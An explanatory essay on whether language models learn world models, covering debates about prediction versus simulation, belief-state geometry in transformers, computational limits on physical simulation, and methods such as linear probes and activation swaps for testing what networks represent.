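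Ordinary text contains easier problems of the same kind as cracking hashes, which nobody expects a language model to do. Yudkowsky mentions lists that give the product of two primes and then the primes. Whoever wrote "8,633 = 89 × 97" probably multiplied the primes, but the network has to find them from the product. Habryka expects networks to handle complicated arithmetic and difficult geography questions largely by solving them, without simulating the person who wrote the answer. Imitating people can work this way too. An actor in a historical film may study the period and solve problems using knowledge the character lacks, and little of that resembles the character's own thinking. Habryka accepts that a perfect simulation of the Earth would also predict its text perfectly, but it would need far more computation than any language model has.

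Yudkowsky argues that predicting exactly which mistake someone will make takes more ability than making it, so the training task is harder than being a human, and a network that does it well probably won't think like one. Critics replied that a task's difficulty is a poor guide to what a limited network will learn from it. One of them imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in code. Perfect play requires breaking the code, but a program trained on the game might win only a third of the time.

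Critics also pointed out that simulation is sometimes the easiest way to predict text. If a child who forgets to carry writes 47 + 38 = 75, a model can most easily predict that answer by adding the way the child does. The hash example therefore shows that predicting some text requires problem solving, but it doesn't show how much of a network's work is problem solving.

Calling a model a "predictor" doesn't settle this either. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that its argument is about the training task, while its title is about the networks that training produces. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* says the emphasis on next-token prediction confuses levels, because at the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of the next sensation.

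The term "simulator" doesn't settle the question either. A reply to *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* suggested that when ChatGPT reviewed non-existent films, it was simulating a world in which they existed, but conceded that essentially every case can be reframed this way.

### A stock of heuristics

The most sceptical view is that a language model has a very large number of heuristics and little or no shared state behind them. Quanta Magazine compares researchers looking for a world model to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant. The researchers hope to find a whole model, but they find pieces that seem to belong to different things.

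The best argument for this view is that heuristics are enough to predict most text. A network with hundreds of billions of parameters has room for a separate rule for almost every common situation, and training does not require the rules to agree. One language model gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan without a coherent map of the streets, but did badly when researchers blocked 1% of them. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that predictive systems tested by researchers at MIT and Harvard had little success applying knowledge to a slightly different domain.

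Hubinger and colleagues reject the loose-collection view for highly capable models. They argue that a model needs some planning or search to predict people, who plan and pursue goals. They also point out that language models contain mechanisms at least as complex as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. An induction head can continue a pattern made of words that never appeared together in training, so it does more than repeat memorised phrases. But it is a simple rule, and a network could contain thousands of such rules without a shared model of the world. The planning argument is stronger because a plan must account for several facts at once.

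### The same story on each view

Suppose a long story mentions that a storm cut off the town's electricity at noon. Several pages later, at nine in the evening, a character goes into the kitchen to make coffee.

If the network has one connected model with graded detail, it represents the power cut as part of the situation, so it should predict that the electric kettle won't work, that the street is dark and that the character's phone may be running low. A network with models of behaviour should do just as well in a familiar kind of blackout story, but it may make mistakes if the story combines the blackout with something unusual, such as a house that makes its own electricity by an invented method. A problem solver in Habryka's sense might ignore the power cut until the text raises a question that depends on it, such as how the character will boil water, and then work out the answer. A network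 with only heuristics is likely to predict from "kitchen", "evening" and "coffee" that the character switches on the kettle, and the noon storm has no effect on that prediction unless some rule happens to connect the storm to the kettle.

Of these, only the connected model guarantees that the parts will fit together. It also gives the most reason to trust a network in new situations, since a change to one fact carries through to the rest. Problem solving can also extend to new cases, but only where the text prompts the network to do it.

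The views could also each be partly true of the same network. It could use heuristics for small talk, solve equations for a textbook problem, and keep a connected model of the characters in a novel. Each view is then a claim about how much of the network works that way, which is much harder to refute than a claim about the whole network.

### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as *Understanding AI* reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann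 Hypothesis* (2026). Anyone who thinks such systems are only collections of heuristics has to explain how one could help produce a long, consistent argument that nobody had written before.

Part of the explanation could be that Lean supplied the consistency. Definitions and earlier results stay in the file, so the network doesn't have to hold them all in its activations, and Lean rejects any step that contradicts them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge also describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. But Lean accepts every valid step, even one that leads nowhere, so it can't choose a promising direction. If heuristics chose the direction, they worked on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years, and they combined in ways no training example could have shown. Rules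 that general are no longer heuristics, and it is more natural to say that the system has a good partial model of mathematics.

The proof is much weaker evidence against the claim that different domains share little state, because nothing in it required Claude's model of prime numbers to agree with its model of kitchens.

The proof also doesn't show that Claude simulates physics. Prime numbers have no mass, position or speed, and they don't change with time. The text contains all the definitions a proof needs, while a story about a falling mug leaves out the hardness of the floor and the thickness of the ceramic. A system working on a proof can also check at once whether a step is valid, but no such checker exists for an imagined fall. AI companies also train their systems on more than text prediction, so the ability to prove theorems may come largely from training in which the system solves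 problems and a program checks the answers. Of the views described here, the result fits Habryka's best. A system could prove a theorem about the equations of fluid flow and still have no representation of how spilled coffee spreads across a floor when it writes a story.

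## How much physical detail text prediction needs and can afford

The extreme version of the physics-level view, in which a model predicts from atoms upward, makes demands that anyone can check with a calculator.

### The microstate of a mug of water

A mole of water weighs 18 grams and contains 6.02 × 10²³ molecules, so a 250-millilitre mug holds about 8.4 × 10²⁴ of them. Water's entropy gives the number of bits needed to specify their microstate, because entropy measures how many microstates would look the same from outside. At room temperature it is about 70 joules per kelvin for each mole. Dividing by the gas constant, 8.31, and by $\ln 2$ converts this to bits:

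$$\frac{70}{8.31\times 0.693}\approx 12\ \text{bits per molecule}$$

The whole mug therefore takes about 10²⁶ bits to describe. A page of English has around 3,000 characters, and a good predictor needs roughly one bit for each, so the page carries about 3,000 bits. Even if all of them described the water, almost all of the 10²⁶ bits would remain unspecified. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at perhaps four bits per token, carries 6 × 10¹³ bits, less than a trillionth of what one mug requires. These figures support janus's remark that text doesn't specify the microscopic state.

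Language models also fall far short of the computation needed to simulate every molecule in the mug. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard estimate that a forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token. If a network uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those active parameters count. A network with 100 billion active parameters does 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Updating every molecule in the mug once, at a single operation each, would take as much arithmetic as 42 trillion forward passes. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training this network on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly one for each molecule in the mug.

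One update would also cover very little time. Molecular dynamics programs, which simulate matter by calculating the forces between molecules, advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), because the bonds in a water molecule vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds. The mug's fall from the table lasts 0.39 seconds, or 3.9 × 10¹⁴ steps. At one operation per molecule per step, simulating the fall would take 3.3 × 10³⁹ operations. Ten thousand processors, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 750 times the age of the universe to finish. Real programs use hundreds or thousands of times more operations per molecule.

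Chaos adds a problem that faster computers wouldn't solve. In a chaotic system, a small error $\delta_0$ in the starting state grows exponentially:

$$\delta(t)=\delta_0\,2^{t/\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is the time an error takes to double. Molecules in a liquid collide constantly, and each collision magnifies small errors, so $\tau$ is very short. If $\tau$ is a picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds), the fall lasts for 390 billion doublings. Predicting where the molecules will be when the mug lands would then require knowing each starting position to 390 billion more binary digits than the prediction needs. Quantum mechanics rules out knowing both a molecule's position and its speed anywhere near that exactly.

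But chaos affects averages much less. The molecules move through so many arrangements that the temperature of the coffee a minute later hardly depends on where any of them started. Sometimes a tiny detail does have a visible effect, as when a flaw in the glaze determines whether the mug breaks into five pieces or seven. A writer may then mention the seven pieces, but a predictor with no information about the flaw can only give each number a probability. It could estimate those probabilities from past examples of broken mugs, without simulating atoms.

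### Averages, samples and longer computation

A physics-level model need not follow every molecule, which is the best reply to this calculation. Engineers routinely apply physical laws to averages. Treated as a solid body, the falling mug can be described with only twelve numbers, three each for its position, velocity, orientation and spin. Updating them in 39 steps of a hundredth of a second, at 100 operations a step, takes 3,900 operations. That is about a fifty-millionth of the computation in a forward pass, so the amount of computation is no reason to doubt that a network could do it.

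Sloshing coffee is harder to simulate. A simulation that divides the 250 millilitres into cells one millimetre across and advances them in steps of a millisecond has 250,000 cells and 390 steps. At 1,000 operations per cell per step, it needs about 10¹¹ operations. The network with 100 billion parameters does twice that many in a single forward pass, but each step of the simulation needs the result of the previous one, and a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models studied in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026), has 32 layers and a list of 4,096 activations for each token. Neither 390 sequential steps nor 250,000 cells would fit without a great deal of compression. The network would need a shortcut, such as a rule for how far coffee usually spreads.

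Sampling also reduces the computation needed. A molecular dynamics program can estimate the viscosity of water from 10,000 molecules over ten nanoseconds. At 1,000 operations per molecule per step, this takes 10¹⁴ operations, the same number as 500 forward passes. A separate simulation of the mug can then use this viscosity.

Many current systems also use far more computation than one forward pass. A system that reasons for 100,000 tokens before answering does 100,000 forward passes, and each can use what the earlier ones wrote, which allows long chains of dependent steps. A system that can run code can also write a fluid simulation and let an ordinary processor do the arithmetic. The system as a whole would then predict by simulating physical variables step by step, although the network might represent only enough about fluids to write the program and interpret the result.

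The reply supports a physics-level view in which the variables are averages, but not the claim that one set of laws covers everything, because laws for averages still need separate facts about each material. The reply also applies less to training on ordinary text, when the network makes each prediction in one forward pass. Training can then only reward physics that the network can compute in that pass.

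### What a perfect predictor must keep track of

Cost aside, there is the question of how much detail text prediction requires. Computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction, gives an exact answer in terms of causal states. Two histories $h$ and $h'$, which here are two texts so far, belong to the same causal state when every possible continuation is equally likely after both:

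$$h\sim h'\iff P(w_1\cdots w_L\mid h)=P(w_1\cdots w_L\mid h')$$

This must hold for every length $L$ and every sequence of tokens $w_1\cdots w_L$. Causal states are the coarsest grouping of the past that keeps all of its power to predict the future (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024, *Software in the natural world*). A predictor that merges two of them will be wrong about some continuation, and splitting one adds a distinction that doesn't improve its predictions.

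The definition covers the whole future, while training scores only the next token. But if a continuation is more likely after $h$ than after $h'$, then by the chain rule a perfect predictor must give different next-token probabilities for the two histories at some point in that continuation. A predictor that keeps only a running summary must therefore include the causal state in it. A transformer can still access the earlier tokens, so it could in principle compute the difference between the histories later, when it becomes relevant.

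A toy system with two hidden variables shows what a perfect predictor can leave out. Suppose a kettle is either on or off, and one particular water molecule is in its left or right half. Every minute, someone writes "steam" or "quiet" in a log. They write "steam" 90% of the time when the kettle is on and 20% of the time when it is off. From one minute to the next, the kettle stays as it is with a probability of 80%. The molecule changes sides more often when the kettle is on, but never affects the kettle or the writer. If $k$ is the state of the kettle and $m$ is the side the molecule is on, the probability of the next word is

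$$P(w\mid h)=\sum_k\sum_m P(k,m\mid h)\,P(w\mid k)=\sum_k P(k\mid h)\,P(w\mid k)$$

The molecule doesn't affect the prediction because the probabilities of left and right always add up to the probability of $k$. It doesn't affect later predictions either, because the kettle's next state depends only on its current one.

If the kettle is equally likely to be on or off at the start and the first entry is "steam", the probability that it was on rises to 0.45/0.55, or 82%. A minute later, the probability that it is on is 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2, or 69%, which makes the chance of another "steam" 68%. A predictor that also tracked the molecule would divide the 69% between "on, left" and "on, right", then add the two back together, so tracking the molecule would not change its loss on any possible log.

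In this example, each causal state corresponds to a degree of belief that the kettle is on. The kettle has only two states, but the belief can take infinitely many values. A perfect predictor can therefore need more states than the process that produced the text.

The molecule is irrelevant only because it never affects the log. If one writer in a million recorded which side it was on, a perfect predictor would have to track it. A causal state depends only on the text so far, so it can't contain more information than the text does. For a page of text, that is about 3,000 bits, compared with 10²⁶ for the mug. This limits the state that a predictor must track, but not the rules it needs to get from that state to the right probabilities. For an instrument log, those rules may well include a physical law.

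### Beliefs inside transformers

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trained networks hold beliefs like these. The experiments used hidden Markov models, which, like the kettle, have hidden states that change at random and produce tokens. One of them, called Mess3, had three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. The researchers trained a small transformer, with four layers and 64 activations per token, to predict the next token without ever showing it the hidden states.

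An ideal observer's belief about Mess3 consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so each belief is a point in a triangle. The observer updates its belief after every letter, as in the kettle example, and the points it can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief for every input. They then fitted a probe, a small model (here a linear formula) that estimates a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The points it recovered from the last layer formed the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually as the network trained, and it also appeared when they fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

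With Mess3, a belief and its next-token probabilities carry much the same information, so the network might have represented only the probabilities. The two are easier to tell apart in a process called RRXOR, which produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. There are 36 beliefs an observer can have, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next bit. The distances between beliefs, as read from the network's activations, matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, but matched differences in next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. (R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for.) The network therefore kept information that it didn't need for predicting the next token but would need for later ones. The probe could recover the RRXOR beliefs only by combining the activations from all the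 layers.

Shai and colleagues showed that the network contained the beliefs but did not test whether it used them. Later work has begun to address that question. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens, carry out a restricted form of Bayesian updating. The heads update in parallel, while an ideal observer would update one token at a time.

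Balcells and colleagues moved from toy networks to six open language models. They prompted each one with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed themselves. Probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers also changed the activations to see whether the output changed as predicted. When they replaced one belief with another, the predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

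The language models predicted less well than the probe results might suggest. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as good as those of a rule that looks at only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that the models could predict well. They couldn't establish whether the part of a belief that matters only for later tokens affects later predictions.

None of these hidden states was physical. Researchers also know far less about beliefs in models reading ordinary prose. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) makes this objection to the original experiment, in which the hidden Markov model governed the entire toy language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search through Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on natural text, that found 13 candidate structures. Only a few passed a test of whether they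 carried predictive information beyond their individual features, and the paper calls this evidence preliminary.

### One joint belief or several separate ones

The experiments most relevant to partial models, reported in *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), combined the outputs of five hidden processes into single tokens. A token such as "347" stood for five smaller symbols that did not appear separately in the training data. Each process had three possible hidden states. A joint belief, which covers every combination of states, needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need two each, or ten in total.

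When the processes were independent, about 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the trained network's activations, and the network represented the processes almost entirely separately. A larger network did much the same, even though its 480 activations per token were more than enough for the joint belief. Separate beliefs lose no accuracy when the processes are independent. The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer couldn't tell which tokens were genuine, so beliefs about the five processes became correlated, and separate beliefs lost some accuracy. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was heavy, they later used more dimensions to recover what they had missed.

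Shai and colleagues call this an inductive bias, meaning a learner's tendency to prefer some of the solutions that fit its data over others. Size alone would also push a language model toward separate beliefs, because a joint belief about 100 things with three states each needs about 5 × 10⁴⁷ dimensions, while separate beliefs need 200.

This supports one part of the partial-models view, because the networks learned separate representations even when a joint one would have predicted better. For independent processes, separate beliefs still add up to a complete and consistent description. But a network can miss connections between processes, as when it tracks the storm and the kettle separately. Those connections can matter more when information is missing. In an example from *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), an observer who saw the symbols of two interacting processes needed eight dimensions,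 but an observer who saw only one process's symbols needed 22. Text always leaves out much of what happened, so a model of text may often need to track things together that someone on the scene could track separately.

### When a coarse level predicts itself

The toy molecule was irrelevant because it never affected the log. The molecules in a real cup of coffee do affect what people write, but almost entirely through averages such as temperature. Rosas and colleagues give an exact condition for when an average is enough. Let $X$ be the detailed description and $Z$ a coarse one calculated from it. The coarse level is informationally closed if

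$$I(Z_{\text{past}};Z_{\text{future}})=I(X_{\text{past}};Z_{\text{future}})$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. In other words, someone who already knows the history of $Z$ can't predict its future any better by learning the details. Rosas and colleagues prove that closure in this sense is equivalent to a causal kind, in which setting the coarse variables gives all the control over their future that anyone could have. They compare such levels to software. The result of the command c = a + b depends on a and b, whatever the electrons in the transistors are doing.

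One example is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one of the $n$ molecules is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with probability $q$. If $z$ molecules are on the left, the number on the left falls by one with probability $qz/n$ and rises by one with probability $q(n-z)/n$. With 40 molecules, 30 of them on the left, and $q$ equal to one half, these probabilities are 37.5% and 12.5%, regardless of which 30 are on the left. Tracking only the count reduces about a trillion arrangements to 41 possible values without making predictions of the count any less accurate.

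Everyday physics has levels of description that contain nearly enough information to predict their own future states. The path of a falling coffee mug depends on its position, velocity and spin and hardly at all on its molecules. The average temperature of stirred coffee is nearly enough to predict how it cools, but it is less adequate for unstirred coffee, which may be hotter at the top than at the bottom. When the mug hits the floor, describing it as a solid body is no longer enough to predict what happens next, because the cracks depend on flaws that this description leaves out.

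Partial models work to the extent that such levels exist. Someone who knows the law of cooling can predict temperatures without knowing anything about cracks, and a network might learn about each from different kinds of text. However, closure is a property of the system being described. It makes a good coarse model possible, but training may not find it.

### Predictors with limited computation

Solomonoff induction favours short programs however long they take to run. Finzi and colleagues redo the comparison for an observer with a time limit $T$. Among the programs fast enough to qualify, they look for the program $P^*$ that gives the shortest total description of the data:

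$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\big\{\,|P|+\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\big\}$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the program that minimizes the sum the data's epiplexity. It measures how much structure an observer with computation limit $T$ can learn from the data, while the second term measures what still looks random to that observer. Both depend on $T$, so data that looks mostly random to one observer can have a lot of learnable structure for an observer with a different limit.

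Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so the complete "physics" fits on one line. They trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the networks quickly learned to predict perfectly. Under rule 54 they improved slowly and learned a lot of structure. Under rule 30 they learned nothing useful, although its law is as short as the other two. In another experiment, a transformer learned to predict the result of eight steps of rule 30. Learning to predict well led to the law when the network had enough computation to apply it, and 48 steps of rule 30 required too much.

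In another experiment with rule 54, some networks could write out intermediate rows before giving the final one. With little computation, these networks did worse than those that predicted the final row directly. The direct predictors probably relied on larger patterns, such as shapes that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the networks that wrote out the steps suddenly did better, and their epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned the short exact rule and were applying it repeatedly.

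This is the best experimental support for the idea that more computation can lead a predictor to replace many special rules with one underlying law. But Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon in natural data, where more computation usually reveals more structure. The task was also easier because the network saw every cell of the automaton at the start. When the researchers hid a few cells and asked for the result of four steps of rule 30, the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number hidden, as it would if the network had to try every possible setting of the missing cells. A story about a mug leaves out about 10²⁶ bits of physical detail. A predictor can't try every possibility, so it has to use averages, samples or rules about mugs.

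### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) go beyond prediction in *General agents contain world models* and ask what a system must learn in order to act well. Their theorem concerns an agent that can observe every state of an environment with a finite number of states. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities don't change over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. If a mug can break, for example, the agent must also have some way of getting back to an unbroken one.

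The agent receives goals made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence. Its failure rate $\delta$ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent: if the best agent would succeed with probability $p$, this one succeeds with probability at least $(1-\delta)p$. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can work out estimates $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of the environment's probabilities, with an error of at most

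$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent has to choose between two incompatible goals, such as making a mug break in at most 30 of 100 drops or in more than 30. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If we vary the number 30, the point where the agent's choice switches shows how often its behaviour implies that mugs break.

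If mugs break half the time, the agent's failure rate is 10%, and it can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, the estimate of how often mugs break is guaranteed to be within 7.5 percentage points of the truth. Halving this margin takes about four times as many sub-goals. For rare events, the margin is larger relative to the true probability. If mugs break only 1% of the time, it is about 1.5 percentage points, so the agent could treat mugs as unbreakable and still satisfy the theorem.

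The guarantee applies only to the variables that define the environment's states. If a mug's possible states are "on the table", "on the floor" and "in pieces", the theorem guarantees a model of how mugs move between those states, but not a model of forces or molecules. It would guarantee a model of the microstate only for an agent that could observe microstates and reliably achieve long sequences of goals about them. A capable household robot would therefore need a good model of households, but that model could be coarse and leave out rare events.

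The theorem applies even less directly to a plain text predictor, which takes no actions and has no goals. It applies more directly to a language model working as an agent on long tasks, although such a model sees only part of its environment and its outputs are partly random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to such agents and environments. Long tasks matter because Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that is perfect at achieving immediate outcomes, but only those, need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

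In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from an agent that failed completely at some goals, and the average error shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals. They used only the agent's choices, so their theorem proves that its behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent represents the model's probabilities in its activations or uses them to plan.

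## When something decoded from a network counts as its world model

Researchers usually start with a probe to find out what a network represents. A probe can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with how the network makes its predictions, so its accuracy falls well short of proving that the network has a world model, though people often treat it as proof.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the temperature of the coffee in a story. She collects passages for which she knows the temperature, runs the model on each one and records the activations at one layer. Real layers have thousands of activations per token, but suppose this one has two:

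| Passage | First activation | Second activation | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has just poured the coffee | 3 | 1 | 90°C |
| Ten minutes have gone by | 2 | 1 | 70°C |
| A long phone call has just ended | 1 | 0 | 40°C |

A linear probe estimates the temperature as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The weights that fit these passages are

$$\hat T=20\,h_1+10\,h_2+20$$

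where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activations. The researcher then tries the probe on a new passage with activations 2 and 0. It gives 60°C, which is a good estimate if the coffee in that passage is at 62°C.

The new passage is essential because the probe would have fitted the first three whatever temperatures she had written down. A formula with three adjustable numbers can match almost any three values. With 4,096 activations, a linear probe can match almost any 4,097 values. Researchers therefore score a probe on passages they didn't use to fit it.

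A high score on new passages shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract information about the temperature, for passages like those in the test. It doesn't show where the information came from or whether the network uses it.

### Why a probe can succeed

Sometimes a probe decodes information that was already in the input. If the passages mention steam whenever the coffee is hot, a probe can find the temperature from the word "steam". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much probes can find in words alone, using static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words each word tends to appear with. He averaged the vectors for the words in a place's name and fitted a linear probe to predict where the place is. With no language model involved, the probe reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for latitude and longitude. The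 same kind of probe reached about 0.88 on the activations of Llama-2-7B, so the language model added a good deal. But a researcher who found an R² of 0.55 inside a network, and never tested the words alone, might have wrongly concluded that the network had built a map of the world.

The probe may also compute the decoded quantity itself. Suppose a layer encodes the height of a table. A probe that is a small neural network could use that height to calculate how fast a mug would land after falling off, even if the language model never did. This is the main reason researchers use linear probes, which can't do much computation. Even a simple probe can memorise which words go with which answers, so researchers also run control tasks, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). They give each word a random label and train the same probe to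 predict it. If the probe does well on random labels, its success on the real ones is little evidence of what the layer encodes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) mentions another check, which is to measure how much data the probe needs before it predicts well.

Finally, the network may have computed the quantity and used it. A probe can't establish this, as *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows with small transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could recover how deeply nested the current position was, how far apart positions were in the nesting, and which open bracket had to close next. The transformers did their task almost as well after the researchers removed the depth and distance information from the activations, but performance collapsed when the researchers blocked access to the bracket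 that had to close next.

A failed probe isn't conclusive either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes networks that count objects in images. Changing certain activations in the middle layers changed the count, even though probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

### A definition with a diagram

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn these concerns into a definition. The basic idea is that a network's calculation passes through a simplified state of the world:

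$$\begin{array}{ccccc}
X & \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} & Z & \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} & Y\\
{\scriptstyle\alpha}\big\uparrow & & \big\downarrow{\scriptstyle g} & & \\
W & \xrightarrow{\;\varphi_1\;} & M & &
\end{array}$$

One of their examples is a 2017 network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Its developers found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or annoyed.

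| Symbol | Meaning | In the review network |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | The world | The reviewers and their feelings |
| $\alpha$ | How the world produces the data | Writing and collecting reviews |
| $X$ | The input | The text of a review |
| $f_1$ | The first part of the network | The calculations that set the neurons |
| $Z$ | The activations | The values of the neurons |
| $f_2$ | The rest of the network | The calculations after that |
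| $Y$ | The output | Probabilities for the next character |
| $M$ | The world model | The reviewer's sentiment |
| $\varphi_1$ | How the world reduces to $M$ | A person's judgement of the sentiment |
| $g$ | The probe | Reading the value of one neuron |

The activations contain a world model $M$ if both routes from the world to $M$ give the same result:

$$\varphi_1=g\circ f_1\circ\alpha$$

The functions on the right side of the equation apply from right to left. If a customer's new kettle leaks, a person would say that the customer is annoyed. By the other route, the customer writes a review, the network processes it, and the probe's reading of the neuron should also indicate annoyance. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately, and Li and colleagues accept that a network may combine a world model with assorted heuristics.

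Without further conditions, almost anything decoded from a network would count as a world model, because $g$ could be any function of the activations. Li and colleagues therefore require $g$ and $\varphi_1$ to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For $g$, this usually means linear functions or single neurons. For $\varphi_1$, which starts from the real world, "simple" may have to mean a description that people can understand.

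Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same result. The word vectors show why this condition is necessary, and so do physical data. A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens says that, under mild conditions, repeated measurements of one quantity contain the full state of the system. For a pendulum, whose state consists of an angle and a speed, five successive measurements are enough. If a network has read a series of angles, finding the speed in its activations may therefore show only that the network preserved information already in its input. Because inputs and activations can differ greatly in size, Li and colleagues also suggest replacing the first part of the network with a random function. If a simple probe still works, training probably didn't produce what the probe found.

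The output can make a result trivial too. Finding sentiment inside a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative is no surprise. A world model is "emergent" if no simple function of the output gives $M$. Decoding a temperature from a network is therefore more interesting when the network is predicting the word "ouch" than when it is answering the question "How hot is the coffee?"

For a world model to be "causal", it must determine some aspect of the output. If $h$ picks out this aspect, there must be a function $\varphi_2$ that predicts it from $M$:

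$$h\circ f_2=\varphi_2\circ g$$

The developers of the review network tested this by fixing the value of the sentiment neuron while the network generated text. One value produced positive reviews, and the other produced negative ones. A "complete" causal model would determine the entire output, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find one in ChatGPT. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* points out that a map is only useful to someone who can read it. The causal condition addresses this point by requiring that the rest of the network use the information, whereas a probe shows that a researcher can decode it.

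Li and colleagues call a world model "local" if the equations hold only for some situations, such as stories about kitchens. They speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. That would fit the partial-models view, but the definition would also allow a model that works everywhere.

The definition covers the state of the world but not how it changes, so a network can satisfy it without computing later states from earlier ones. It also doesn't specify a level of detail. $M$ could be a temperature in degrees or just "hot" and "cold", and the same activations may satisfy the definition for both.

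### Swapping one value for another

The usual way to test the causal condition is to take a value from one run of the network and put it into another. Suppose a probe's weights point in the direction $u$, scaled to length one. Let $h$ be the activations for the text under study and $h'$ those for a second text, the donor. The researcher replaces $h$ with

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+u\,(u\cdot h'-u\cdot h)$$

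and lets the network finish its forward pass. If $u$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $h$ is (5, 0), the original value along $u$ is 3. If the donor's value is 8, the new activations are (5, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (8, 4), and their value along $u$ is 8. Everything at right angles to $u$ stays the same.

If $u$ carries the temperature of the coffee and the network uses it, a story about lukewarm coffee should now continue as if the coffee were scalding. Such a change in the story is much better evidence than a drop in accuracy, since damaging a network almost anywhere can make it less accurate.

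Causal abstraction extends this test from one variable to a whole algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain it with a task used on children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being the same or different. Two diamonds followed by two smiling faces should get a "yes", because both pairs match. Two diamonds followed by a smiling face and a frowning one should get a "no". A simple algorithm has three steps:

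1. Check whether the first two pictures match, and call the result $B_1$.
2. Check whether the last two match, and call the result $B_2$.
3. Answer "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree.

A network can implement these steps without a separate unit for each. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are numbers representing the first two pictures, one unit might compute $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ and another $\max(0,x_2-x_1)$. Both outputs are zero exactly when the pictures match, so the two units together serve as $B_1$.

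To test the match, a researcher runs the network on two diamonds followed by a smiling and a frowning face, then replaces the activations for $B_2$ with those from a run in which the last two faces were the same. In the algorithm, this swap changes the answer from "no" to "yes". If the network works the same way, its answer should change too. The score is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

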